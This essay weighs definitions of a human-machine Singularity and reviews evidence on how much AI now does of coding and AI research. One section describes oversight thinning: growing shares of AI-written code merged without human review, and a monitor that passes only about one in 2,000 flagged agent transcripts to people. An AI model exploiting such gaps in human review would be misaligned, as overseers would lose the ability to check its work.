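### Beating every unaided human

Capability is the closest of the five to Vinge's own standard. One could measure it by comparing the coupled system with the best unaided people on the same tasks. This test is demanding for a separate machine, which starts behind people and has to overtake them, but a coupled system starts level because it includes a person. If the world's best mathematician has a slightly useful calculator, the pair already does a little better than the mathematician alone. If the best person in every other field has a similarly useful tool, coupled systems beat every unaided human at everything.

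Nobody would call that a Singularity, so the definition must include a minimum margin by which the coupled system must win. No particular margin is an obvious choice.

The definition also needs a test for winning across most intellectual work. If the test is to beat each individual over the whole range of subjects, a university without computers would pass, because it knows far more than any one person. It would pass even if, in every subject, somebody outside was better than its professor. A stricter test would require the system to beat the best person in each field, which is probably what most people have in mind.

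The result may also depend on the time limit. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises his three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is especially good at work that they can divide up. A quality superintelligence can do things that people in practice can't do at all. The notes give the example of someone stealing chewing gum from the retailer Target. Over several months, the company is probably much cleverer than any individual at planning its procedures and having somebody on duty, but at the moment of the theft it can react only as fast as that employee.

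So the capability line is blurred in several ways, but it at least measures what the coupled system can do, which is the main reason people care about superhuman intelligence.

### More than half of the thinking

A share seems easier to pin down. In the 1998 email debate, Finney and colleagues discussed a metric that compares total human brainpower with total computer power. Hal Finney assumed that computer power would keep growing as the product of Moore's law and economic growth, and would dominate the combined total within a few decades. If human brainpower is $H$ and computer power is $M$, the machine share is

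$$s = \frac{M}{H+M}$$

Suppose $H$ stays fixed and $M$ doubles every two years, the rate Robin Hanson used in his answer. The last column shows how fast the total, $H+M$, grows.

| Doublings before (−) or after parity | Machine power relative to human | Machine share | Growth of the total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1/8 | 11% | 5% |
| −1 | 1/2 | 33% | 14% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 21% |
| 1 | 2 | 67% | 28% |
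| 3 | 8 | 89% | 37% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 99.9% | 41% |

For the machine share to go from 10 to 90 per cent, machine power has to rise from one ninth of human power to nine times as much. That is an 81-fold increase, or 6.3 doublings, and would take almost 13 years. The share rises fastest at 50 per cent, but there is no qualitative change at that point. The peak at 50 per cent also depends on plotting the share against time. If the share is plotted against machine power itself, it rises fastest at the beginning, when the first computers appear.

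The table also supports Hanson's doubt that this would be fast enough for Vinge. However large the machine share becomes, the total never grows by more than about 41 per cent a year, although even that is far faster than economists would expect.

Finney was more interested in what happens after parity. He thought that if computers had problem-solving methods comparable to people's, and thousands, then millions, then billions of times humanity's computing power, problem-solving ability might plausibly increase by a similar factor. At Hanson's rate, computers would reach those levels about 20, 40 and 60 years after parity, so the changes that would justify the word "Singularity" are decades beyond that point.

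Damien Sullivan objected to comparing the totals because most human intelligence goes on the overhead of being human, such as seeing, hearing, understanding speech and surviving office politics. He thought it would be more interesting to compare the thought an Intel engineer can give to chip design with the power of the chips the engineer is using. If only 1 per cent of human thought counts, machines reach parity with it about 13 years (6.6 doublings) earlier.

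The brain's computing power is even harder to measure. Kendiukhov cites estimates from $3 \times 10^{13}$ to $10^{25}$ operations per second. The highest is about 300 billion times the lowest, a difference of 38 doublings. The 50 per cent line is exact, but at one doubling every two years, the date when machines do half of the thinking is uncertain by more than 75 years, even if everyone agrees on how much computing power the machines have.

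A small human share may also matter more than it seems. In the illustration by Yudkowsky that Hanson criticised, computers match people in about 2035, and ten years later humans are "a vanishing quantity in the equation". Five doublings after parity, people would still supply about 3 per cent of the total thinking. That share is negligible if human and machine thinking add up, but not if the machines need people to finish their part before they can continue.

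### When people leave the loop

Suppose that a project takes people 1,000 hours and machines can do most of it 1,000 times as fast. Call the part that people still have to do $h$, measured as a fraction of the original work. If the steps come one after another, the project speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/1000}$$

This is the same rule that limits Max More's superfast thinkers, with people now as the slow part.

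| Part of the original work left to people | Speed-up | Hours the project takes | Part of those hours spent on human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 500 | 99.9% |
| 10% | 9.9 | 101 | 99% |
| 1% | 91 | 11 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 500 | 2 | 50% |
| None | 1,000 | 1 | 0% |

When the machines take over half of the work, the project goes only twice as fast. When they take over 90 per cent of it, people still account for 99 per cent of the time, so the project would look almost entirely human if measured by time. About nine tenths of the possible speed-up comes from handing over the last 1 per cent of the work.

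This counts against integration as the defining mark of the Singularity. Closer coupling does help while people remain involved. If better aids made them five times as fast at the 10 per cent of the work they still do, the overall speed-up would rise from about 10 times to 48. But removing them would raise it to 1,000. If the Singularity is supposed to be the largest break in the pace of events, it comes when human and machine thinking separate.

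The argument assumes that people are the only slow part of the work, but they rarely are. According to *Superintelligence 6*, the next set of notes from the same reading group, Kevin Kelly shares More's objection that other processes soon become the bottleneck. Suppose that 5 per cent of the original work consists of laboratory experiments that nobody can speed up, and people do another 1 per cent. The project then goes about 16 times as fast as before. Removing the people raises that only to about 20 times, so the large jump in speed does not occur.

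If people catch the mistakes during the human step, leaving that step out may just produce wrong answers sooner. So the case for a jump is strongest in fields such as software and mathematics, where machines can do the experiments and much of the checking themselves.

### Where the improvement comes from

Bostrom's "crossover" puts the line where people stop doing most of the work of improving the system. He defines it as the point beyond which further improvement is "mainly driven by the system's own actions" and no longer by work that others do on it. It belongs to a simple model:

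$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make progress with a given effort. The crossover is the point after which most of the effort comes from the system itself rather than from outside, so each gain in intelligence also increases the effort available for the next one. Bostrom pictures a machine passing human level first, then the crossover, and later the combined ability of civilisation.

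*Superintelligence 6* restates the crossover as the point at which a project's inputs are mostly its own outputs, and uses Google as an example. If Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster to use, and its employees spend about 0.5 per cent of their working hours searching, they save 0.05 per cent of their time. The next improvement then comes 1.0005 times as fast, which is too small a gain to cause runaway growth. But if Google also fed its employees, organised their thoughts and drove their cars, and then improved all of these services by 10 per cent at once, the employees might become almost 10 per cent more productive, and Google would have reached the crossover.

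The growth rate doesn't jump at the crossover. Suppose the outside world contributes 1 unit of effort, the system contributes $x$, and the system's percentage growth rate is proportional to $1 + x$. The crossover is at $x = 1$. The growth rate is 1.9 at $x = 0.9$ and 2.1 at $x = 1.1$.

Outsiders do become less able to slow growth by refusing to help. Growth would fall by half if they withdrew at the crossover, but by only a tenth if they waited until $x = 9$. This is a good reason to care about the crossover, although the outsiders lose their influence gradually. The crossover also concerns only who does the work. A laboratory's machines could make nearly all of its improvements while people still chose what to improve and when to stop, so "control" is a slightly misleading word for it.

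In a human-machine team, it can be hard to say whether the human or the machine mainly drives improvement. An engineer might produce 100 improvements a year with an AI and 25 without it, while the AI alone produces none. Removing the AI would cut output by 75 per cent, and removing the engineer would cut it by 100 per cent. Measured this way, the two contributions add up to 175 per cent, so it makes little sense to ask which is more than half.

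Using the crossover to define a Singularity by integration raises a further difficulty, because the crossover doesn't measure how closely people and machines are joined. If the system includes people, it passed the crossover long ago, since no one else has ever improved humanity and its tools. If the system is only the machines, the crossover measures how far people have dropped out of improving them.

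One participant in the reading group complained that Bostrom gave no quantitative idea of where the crossover was, though he may not have needed one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, from the research organisation Forethought, uses "recursive self-improvement" for everything from people doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it, without treating the halfway point as special. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* puts more weight on whether progress accelerates after full automation, which would make an explosion more likely. An explosion might require AI to improve only software, software and chip technology, or both of those and chip production. Machines could therefore be doing nearly all of the work of improving software while people still did most of the work of improving chip production.

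### Unable to do without the aids

Dependence is probably the easiest of the five to test. One could take away people's aids, give them the same job, and measure how much worse they do, though the result would depend on how long they have. Sullivan doubted that engineers could build new chips quickly without the previous generation. He also thought they might not manage it at all, if keeping track of the design of a Pentium Pro, an Intel processor of the time, exceeded a human's attention span even with lots of paper. Dependence therefore covers both jobs that would take ten times as long without computers and jobs that nobody could ever finish without them.

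Dependence can also increase while the coupled system gets no better. Suppose a group of doctors scores 100 on a diagnostic test with a computer and 50 without one. Ten years later they still score 100 with the computer, but only 10 without it because they are out of practice. Their dependence, measured by the ratio of the two scores, has grown fivefold. Conversely, a team might do superhuman work with its machines and still practise regularly without them, as pilots practise landing by hand.

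This makes dependence a poor mark of superhuman intelligence. Dependence still matters because it affects whether people could reverse course. A society that has forgotten how to run its power grid without software can't simply switch the software off, however unintelligent the software is. Dependence is therefore close to a point of no return, except that people can relearn a skill if they have enough time and someone has kept the manuals.

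### Unable to follow

Comprehension, as Kurzweil uses the term in his answers about the book, depends on pace, and for a single reader the crossing point can be sharp. Suppose a specialist needs a week to understand each advance in her field. She can keep up with 50 advances a year, but at 60 she falls behind by about 8 every year and never catches up unless the field slows down. People can move the crossing point by reorganising. Two specialists who divide the subject can handle 104 advances a year between them, and a good textbook may halve the time each advance takes to learn.

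Finney similarly worried that new ideas might come out of laboratories far faster than society could absorb them, and that "social shear" might follow, with some people pushing ahead, others hanging back and others trying to hold society together. Hanson replied that economic growth had long been like this, because there had always been many more ideas than anyone could put into practice. If he is right, most people fell behind most fields long ago, and there was no single moment when this happened that could be called the Singularity.

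The comprehension line matters mainly because people who can't follow some work may be unable to check it. But people can sometimes check work they don't understand. Someone with no idea how a computer found the factors of a very large number can still multiply them together to confirm that they are right. Work can also be hard to understand without being the product of great intelligence. Programmers regularly fail to understand badly documented code, including their own from a few years earlier.

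### Whether a blurred line is good enough

With share, the difficulty is knowing what to count. The other definitions leave a wide zone in which reasonable people could disagree, and one might object that this makes any crossing point arbitrary. A person with no aids could add a pencil, then a dictionary, a calculator, a search engine and so on. No single tool seems to turn an ordinary thinker into a superhuman one, and if no single step does so, it is hard to see how a hundred steps could.

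This reasoning would also prove that day never turns into night, because no single second makes the difference there either. Yet noon and midnight are plainly different, so a blurred boundary can still separate two real states. People can even agree on a precise line when they need one. Civil twilight, for example, ends in the evening when the centre of the Sun is 6 degrees below the horizon. The choice of 6 degrees is partly a convention, but the sky really does get darker as the Sun sinks.

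This reply works for day and night because everybody agrees on what to measure and the two ends are so far apart. Direct sunlight is about 400,000 times as bright as the light of a full moon, so a few disputed minutes at dusk hardly matter. Capability might also meet these two conditions. A group that solved in an afternoon problems that had defeated every unaided person for a century would be clearly superhuman, wherever one put the line. The share of thinking done by machines meets them less well. A world in which machines do 90 per cent of the thinking might not achieve anything that a world at 10 per cent couldn't, if most of the extra thinking is used for advertising.

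Contrary to the objection's premise, one added tool can sometimes make an enormous difference. Tools can depend on one another, so the last of several may suddenly make the others useful. In the 1,000-hour project, a tool that took over the final 1 per cent of human work would make the whole project go 11 times as fast, though it would do so by replacing the person.

The comparison with dusk still leaves a difficulty, because the Singularity is supposed to be a turning point. The world after a turning point has to differ from the world before it, and the change between them also has to be reasonably short. The 6.3 doublings between a 10 per cent and a 90 per cent share take almost 13 years if machine power doubles every two years, but only about six months if it doubles every month. Historians would probably call the six-month change an event. Whether a blurred crossing point is good enough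 therefore depends partly on how fast people go through it.

### Different fields, different dates

So far, one coupled system has stood for the whole of intellectual work. *Cyborg Periods* (2023), a post based mostly on the ideas of the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, instead divides the change by field. Each field can go through three stages:

- In the human period, people clearly outperform AI, which may start to help a little. The post's examples were high-level organisational decisions and research on making AI safe.
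- In the cyborg period, people and AI have different strengths, and a team of both clearly beats either alone. The examples were programming, trading and visual art.
- In the AI period, AI does about as well alone as with human help, and the human contribution is negligible or harmful. The examples were chess, Go and the Japanese board game shogi.

This gives each field up to two crossing points. The first is a capability line, with a margin built in by the word "clearly", and the second is the point at which people can stop taking part. A Singularity through integration would have to begin between them, in the cyborg period. According to the post, this period may be very short or absent in some fields, while other fields may never reach the AI period that follows. Global supply chains, in the post's account, have been in a cyborg period for decades.

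A commenter on the post proposed locating the two lines by asking how someone with $1,000 for a project would best divide it between human labour and AI. In the human period, they would spend it all on people. In the AI period, they would spend it all on AI, because moving even one dollar to people would make the result worse. In the cyborg period, they would spend some on each, even if the price of either rose or fell tenfold. This test is more practical than counting thoughts, but it measures prices as well as abilities. A large enough fall in the cost of computing could therefore end a cyborg period even if people remained just as good at their work.

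Other commenters disagreed about chess. One argued that a human with a chess program can't play worse than the program alone, since the human can always play the move it suggests. Another replied that a person who only does that contributes nothing, and that the money would be better spent on more hardware. Adding a person can even make the team play worse. If the person's advice is much worse than the program's in 99.9 per cent of cases, and nobody can reliably identify the other 0.1 per cent, the team will play better by ignoring that advice.

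The order in which fields reach the crossing point may matter as much as the dates. If AI transforms culture and AI research first, the post suggests, an ideology might spread that treats handing power to AI as virtuous. If it transforms human coordination and manufacturing first, people might use narrower AI systems to bargain over how much power, if any, to give AI. So two societies with the same average level of integration could be in very different situations.

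Anyone who wants a single date for the Singularity therefore has to decide which fields count. The post suggests that the world could start to feel very strange once any of a few important fields entered its cyborg period, and lists research, coordination, persuasion and cultural evolution as likely ones. Research has a strong claim to come first because it can speed up all the others. But persuasion could also determine which research people fund, and the post observes that people tend to think the decisive transition will be in their own field.

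## How closely people and machines are coupled now

Researchers and AI companies have started to measure how people and machines work together, so one can check some of these lines against evidence. But many of the figures measure how much work people hand to machines, not how closely the two are joined.

Suppose someone writes a report with an AI one paragraph at a time. They exchange 40 messages in a day, correcting each other, and the AI writes half of the words. A year later, the same person types one request, receives the whole report and asks for one change. The AI now writes nearly all of the words, but the two are less closely coupled because they hardly affect each other's work along the way. Clark and Chalmers say that the parts of a coupled system must influence each other while the thinking is going on, which isn't necessary when a person delegates a task with a request and receives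 the result.

### Whether the pair beats its stronger member

Comparing a human-AI pair with a person working alone shows whether the AI improves what the person can do. Testing whether both still contribute requires comparing the pair with the person or the AI alone, whichever does better. If the AI scores higher without the person, the person is making the work worse.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled experiments in which human-AI pairs could be compared both with people working alone and with the stronger member of each pair. On average, the pairs did worse than their stronger member, with a Hedges' $g$ of −0.23. Hedges' $g$ is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the usual spread of scores. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives more detail, from 370 results in 106 experiments. The pairs outperformed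 people working alone by 0.64. They outperformed their stronger member by 0.46 when that was the person, but fell short by 0.54 when it was the AI.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, such as programs that classify cases. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They used 1,955 results from 420 papers, and almost none of the studies were in the earlier analysis. Pairs beat people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations, so if scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70 per cent of people without it. But pairs again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, this time by 0.35. The margins of error for 2024 and 2026 overlap, so there is no good evidence that this gap has changed.

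Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, and those experiments may be unusual. Results also varied greatly between experiments. AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis accepted only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models in it were probably out of date by October 2026. When a person and an AI are about equally good, comparing the pair with whichever scored higher alone makes the pair look slightly worse than it is, because the higher scorer tends to be the luckier one.

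Even in the favourable comparison, the gain from AI falls far short of superhuman intelligence. AI raised the average person's score by about half a standard deviation, while the best of a thousand people working alone would typically score about three standard deviations above the average. The experiments mostly measured how much AI helped whoever took part, and few tested what the best person could do with the best tools.

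Some pairs of people and machines do perform better than either member without the other. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants decided how much stock to order. One group saw only a conventional planning algorithm's recommendation, while another also saw what a language model would order based on it. The second group scored an average of 0.534 over three test cases, about 10 per cent higher than the 0.484 scored by the better of the person and the language model without each other. The gain was very unlikely to be due to chance, but three cases of one task are limited evidence.

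Vaccaro and colleagues also found that pairs did better when the person and the machine divided the job, for example by handling different sub-tasks. They caution that this is only a correlation. If it holds up, it would weaken the case that merging produces the best results, because dividing a job usually means less contact between the two.

### How the human share of chess shrank

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, at chess in 1997. The next year, Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in which each could consult a computer, much like the mixed teams that Vinge had wanted in 1993. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The computers seem to have removed much of Kasparov's advantage, perhaps because the computer helped Topalov avoid tactical mistakes that Kasparov would otherwise have punished.

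In 2005, two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online chess tournament in which grandmasters also had programs to help them. The amateurs were apparently better at choosing which positions to examine and which program to believe. At the time, a well-run team of people and programs could beat either a strong player or a strong program, so chess was in what *Cyborg Periods* calls a cyborg period. It has since entered what the post calls the AI period.

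This could happen without people getting worse. Suppose a player overrules the program on 4 moves in a game and is right about 3 of them. The team then makes 2 more good decisions than the program would have made alone. If the program improves until the player is right about only 1 of the 4, the team makes 2 fewer, even though the player is as good at chess as before. The same effect probably explains much of the difference between the gain of 0.46 and the loss of 0.54 in the 2024 analysis.

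Some fields may not follow chess. The rules of chess determine who won, so a program can learn what works by playing itself millions of times. A researcher has to decide which question to ask, and may wait years to learn whether it was a good one.

### How much of the work machines do

The most striking figures on machines' share of the work come from companies that build AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code its engineers merged into the shared codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines, and other software generated some of the remaining ones, so people wrote less than 20 per cent by hand.

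A high machine share doesn't necessarily mean that people do less. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If people had still written a fifth of that code, each engineer would have been writing 1.6 times as much as before. In practice, many engineers seem to have moved from writing code to directing and reviewing it, and one employee had written none for about five months. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

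In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which the research organisation Epoch AI developed and which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the August work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

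Anthropic worked this out from its own internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-produced work. Sorting work into levels can also make a gradual change look abrupt. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a small improvement would have moved all of them to AL4. The index does suggest that most of the work was still at the collaborative level, since at least 64 per cent was above AL2 but below AL4.

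Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's coding agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, logged 3.1 working days for every eight hours of human labour in the company's research organisation. That is about 76 per cent of the combined working time. In June, agents had still logged less than people. But the article also reported that, by OpenAI's count, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, and that agents rarely did high-level planning.

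OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration*, estimates that between March and October the agents' unaided success rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of that length, and from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours. The rate was 79 per cent for monitoring the training of models, but only 25 per cent for writing the software that runs finished models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), the company acknowledged that part of the rise may have come from researchers choosing different tasks to hand over.

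According to the update, researchers working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model, credited people with every central idea in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said the main idea was his or her own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. This evidence is small and rests on memory, but it is a good example of coupling, because neither the researcher nor Codex would have reached the working version alone, at least by that route.

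Outside the AI laboratories, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed developers at a company with a "2x" productivity mandate. AI came to write about 90 per cent of their pull requests (proposed changes to shared code that colleagues can review before merging).

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who made the decisions in about 400,000 sessions with the programming tool Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the decisions in each session and attributed them to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan.

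The machine share therefore depends heavily on what one counts:

| What one counts | Machine share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests at the company with the mandate | About 90% | *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* |
| Lines of code merged at Anthropic | Over 80% | Anthropic |
| Execution decisions in Claude Code | About 80% | Anthropic |
| Working time in OpenAI's research organisation | About 76% | Calculated from Help Net Security |
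| Planning decisions in Claude Code | About 30% | Anthropic |
| Research and development that Claude "leads" | 26% | Mint |
| Central pre-training ideas in GPT-6 Astra | None | Infobae |

Some groups of programmers and researchers have already passed the 50 per cent line when measured by lines of code or working time, but not when measured by planning decisions or central ideas. Planning decisions and central ideas are better indicators of who controls improvement.

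Control could shift too. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged the suggestions. It preferred those of the best model in November 2025 to the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time, and those of the best model in April 2026 64 per cent of the time. But in another 127 moments, when the researcher's choice had been good, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. People and models seem to make different mistakes, so a team could in principle beat both, but only if someone could tell at the time whose choice was better, which chess players eventually could not do.

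### Who checks the result

When machines write code, people still have to check it, and they are struggling to keep up. At the company with the mandate, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of developers reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent. Automated reviews rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

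Judging by the two shares and the growth in volume, people were reviewing about 2.4 times as many pull requests as at the start, but the number that nobody reviewed had grown about ninefold. Late in the period, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, and *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* concludes that the company kept pace by routing work around human reviewers. When people did review AI-written changes, the time from the first human review to merging was about 20 per cent longer, so the work hadn't become easier to check.

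Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did, but this gap disappeared after adjusting for who had contributed the changes. For contributors who seemed to be running large numbers of agents, the review rate fell below 30 per cent. Similar contributors had a rate of only about 50 per cent before such agents existed, so some of the difference probably comes from the kind of people who adopt agents. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without an explicit review.

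In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Software checks each action before it happens, and a second system looks for problems afterwards. Mint reports that the second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and passes about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to people. This may be sensible, since most flagged transcripts are probably harmless, but people are relying on one machine to screen another's work.

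These figures are only indirect evidence of comprehension, because someone can approve code without understanding it or understand it without filing a review. But if fewer people look at each piece of work, fewer can understand it.

### Whether people lose the skill

The best evidence on dependence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Detection software marks suspicious areas on the screen as the camera moves. The software is easy to switch off, and hospitals already record how often doctors find growths, so researchers can measure how well they do without it.

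*Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced the software. Nineteen experienced doctors performed the 1,443 procedures. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. That is a serious fall if the software caused it, but the study was not randomised, so differences in the patients, the season or some other change at the centres could explain part of it.

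In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after they used similar software. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the software, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. Among the six experienced doctors, it changed little, from 28.3 to 26.7 and then 27.2 per cent. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant loss or gain of skill once the doctors stopped using the software.

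The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The margin of error for the experienced Norwegian doctors is wide enough to include a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, which is nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also showed no measurable gain from the software while they had it, so they may never have relied on it much. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, which makes their results especially uncertain.

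There is also some evidence that training with AI helps. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six doctors, reports that this training improved their later colonoscopies. With so few doctors, one unusually gifted trainee could change the result.

All of this concerns spotting things on a screen, so it is weak evidence about whether programmers could return to writing all their own code or whether scientists would forget how to plan an experiment. In a survey for OpenAI's November update, the median researcher would have given up 30 per cent of the team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months, or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff. These hypothetical trades measure how useful the agents are to researchers, who might still be able to work without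 them.

### How much information can pass between them

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) discusses a survey by Zheng and Meister, who found that people carry out tasks at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Someone typing 120 words a minute presses about 10 keys a second, and each letter carries only about one bit because English is quite predictable, so they produce about 10 bits per second. How hard they press isn't counted, because it doesn't change the text. Zheng and Meister found similar rates for movement, perception and memory. These rates bear on whether a closer merger between people and machines needs a faster connection.

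The estimate of ten bits per second depends on how the task is defined. Counting only which keys a pianist presses, for example, leaves out how hard they press them, which also changes the result. The estimate also excludes thinking that never leads to action. A chess player with 30 legal moves conveys at most about 5 bits by choosing one, even after studying the position for ten minutes. Ten bits per second is therefore a reasonable estimate of how fast people can control something, but a poor measure of how much they contribute.

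Brain implants don't yet get round this limit. In 2023, teams at Stanford and at the University of California, San Francisco, reported in *Nature* that implants had let people with paralysis produce 62 and 78 words a minute by trying to speak, with about a quarter of the words wrong. Calculated the same way as for the typist, that is about 5 or 6 bits per second before allowing for the errors. This is a large improvement for someone who can't speak, but a healthy person would do better with a keyboard. It is also far below the 100 bits per second that Vinge thought would help stroke patients.

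More electrodes could let a machine read the brain faster without helping the person decide any faster. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* suggests that the rate at which people form useful thoughts may rise much more slowly than the speed of the connection. In that case, Vinge's million-bit-per-second connection through the optic trunk would mostly carry information to the person, who would still send back decisions about as slowly as before.

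People can get a lot of work done over a slow connection by delegating. In the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic studied, each prompt led to an average of about 10 actions by Claude and 2,400 words of output. A fast typist can write a 50-word prompt in 25 seconds, but reading 2,400 words takes about ten minutes at an ordinary pace, and checking them takes longer. A person who wanted to follow everything would spend most of the session reading, so understandably many don't.

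### More time with machines and less on each task

Whether people and machines are becoming more closely coupled depends on whether one looks at people or at tasks. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. According to Infobae, each researcher at OpenAI ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per calendar day in October, 11 times as much as in May. Someone who works like this is in contact with machines for much of the day and affects far more of what the machines do than before.

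However, each task gets less of the researcher's attention. If a researcher divided an eight-hour day evenly among 5.7 days of agent work, each day of agent work would get at most 84 minutes of attention. In May, there was only about half a day of agent work per researcher, so human time exceeded agent time. At their busiest, two thirds of researchers ran four or more agents at once, and nobody can think through a problem with four agents at the same moment.

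Ordinary users don't show such a clear move towards delegation. In February 2025, Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reported that 57 per cent of Claude's use was collaborative and 43 per cent was automated, meaning that Claude did the task directly. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that collaboration still made up just over half of the conversations on its website. But when businesses connected Claude to their own software, 77 per cent of use was automated, according to Anthropic's figures for September 2025. Growth in such use could shift the overall balance towards delegation even if nobody changed how they chatted with Claude.

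A person can matter just as much when the coupling is looser. In the Claude Code sessions, the most expert users set off about 12 actions with each prompt, and novices about 5. The experts delegated more at a time, yet their sessions ended in verified success at about twice the novices' rate of 15 per cent. Knowing the subject let them give better instructions and notice when something had gone wrong. Intermediate users already had most of that advantage, though, so a working knowledge of the subject may be most of what a person now needs to bring to such a session.

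## Could the crossing pass unnoticed, and has it already happened?

People who take up new aids one at a time might become part of a superhuman system without noticing. In a 1998 message included in Finney and colleagues' collection, Vinge listed a Singularity that "is not recognizable" among the outcomes and warned that amplification could "sneak up on us". He also recalled an audience member at AAAI-82, a 1982 artificial intelligence conference, who thought the gentle version, the kind Stock later described in *Metaman*, had happened centuries earlier, which would mean that almost everyone had missed it.

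The people taking part in the crossing might miss it even if outsiders notice, or the other way round. People might also see its effects but attribute them to something else. Vinge told Michael Nielsen in 1998 that people might not recognise a superhuman creation as an intelligence, and might take it for another force of nature.

### Why people might miss it

The people taking part may have nothing fixed to compare themselves with. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter (2012) imagined a society of software minds that runs faster and faster. If computers speed up the minds and their surroundings equally, the members' clocks run faster along with their thoughts, so they can detect the change only by looking at the outside world, which seems to slow down.

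People outside the society see it speed up until they can't follow it. They can record it and replay it in slow motion, but they fall further behind as they watch. If the society runs ten times as fast as they do, then after ten years of watching they will have seen only the first year's events. Hutter adds that perfectly compressed information looks exactly like random noise, so an efficient enough society might look like noise too. He concludes that an intelligence explosion "might be unobservable".

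This argument applies only partly to people who merge with machines. An engineer who works with AI can still compare their pace with many things that haven't sped up, such as the Earth's rotation or a pregnancy. But people usually judge their work against that of their colleagues, who probably have the same tools. If everyone's work becomes twice as good, nobody's rank changes. People's performance without the tools also becomes a poor baseline once they are out of practice at working that way, so a fair comparison needs records of what they could do before they had them.

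A large change can also go unnoticed if it happens in small steps. In *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), observed that people soon stop being amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph and start asking when it will write a beautiful novel, as "wonders become routine, and then table stakes". If tools improve by 1 per cent a week, no single week stands out, but the tools are 68 per cent better after a year and about 177 times better after ten. Someone who compares each week only with the one before could miss the change, but anyone who went back to the tools of ten years earlier would see it at once.

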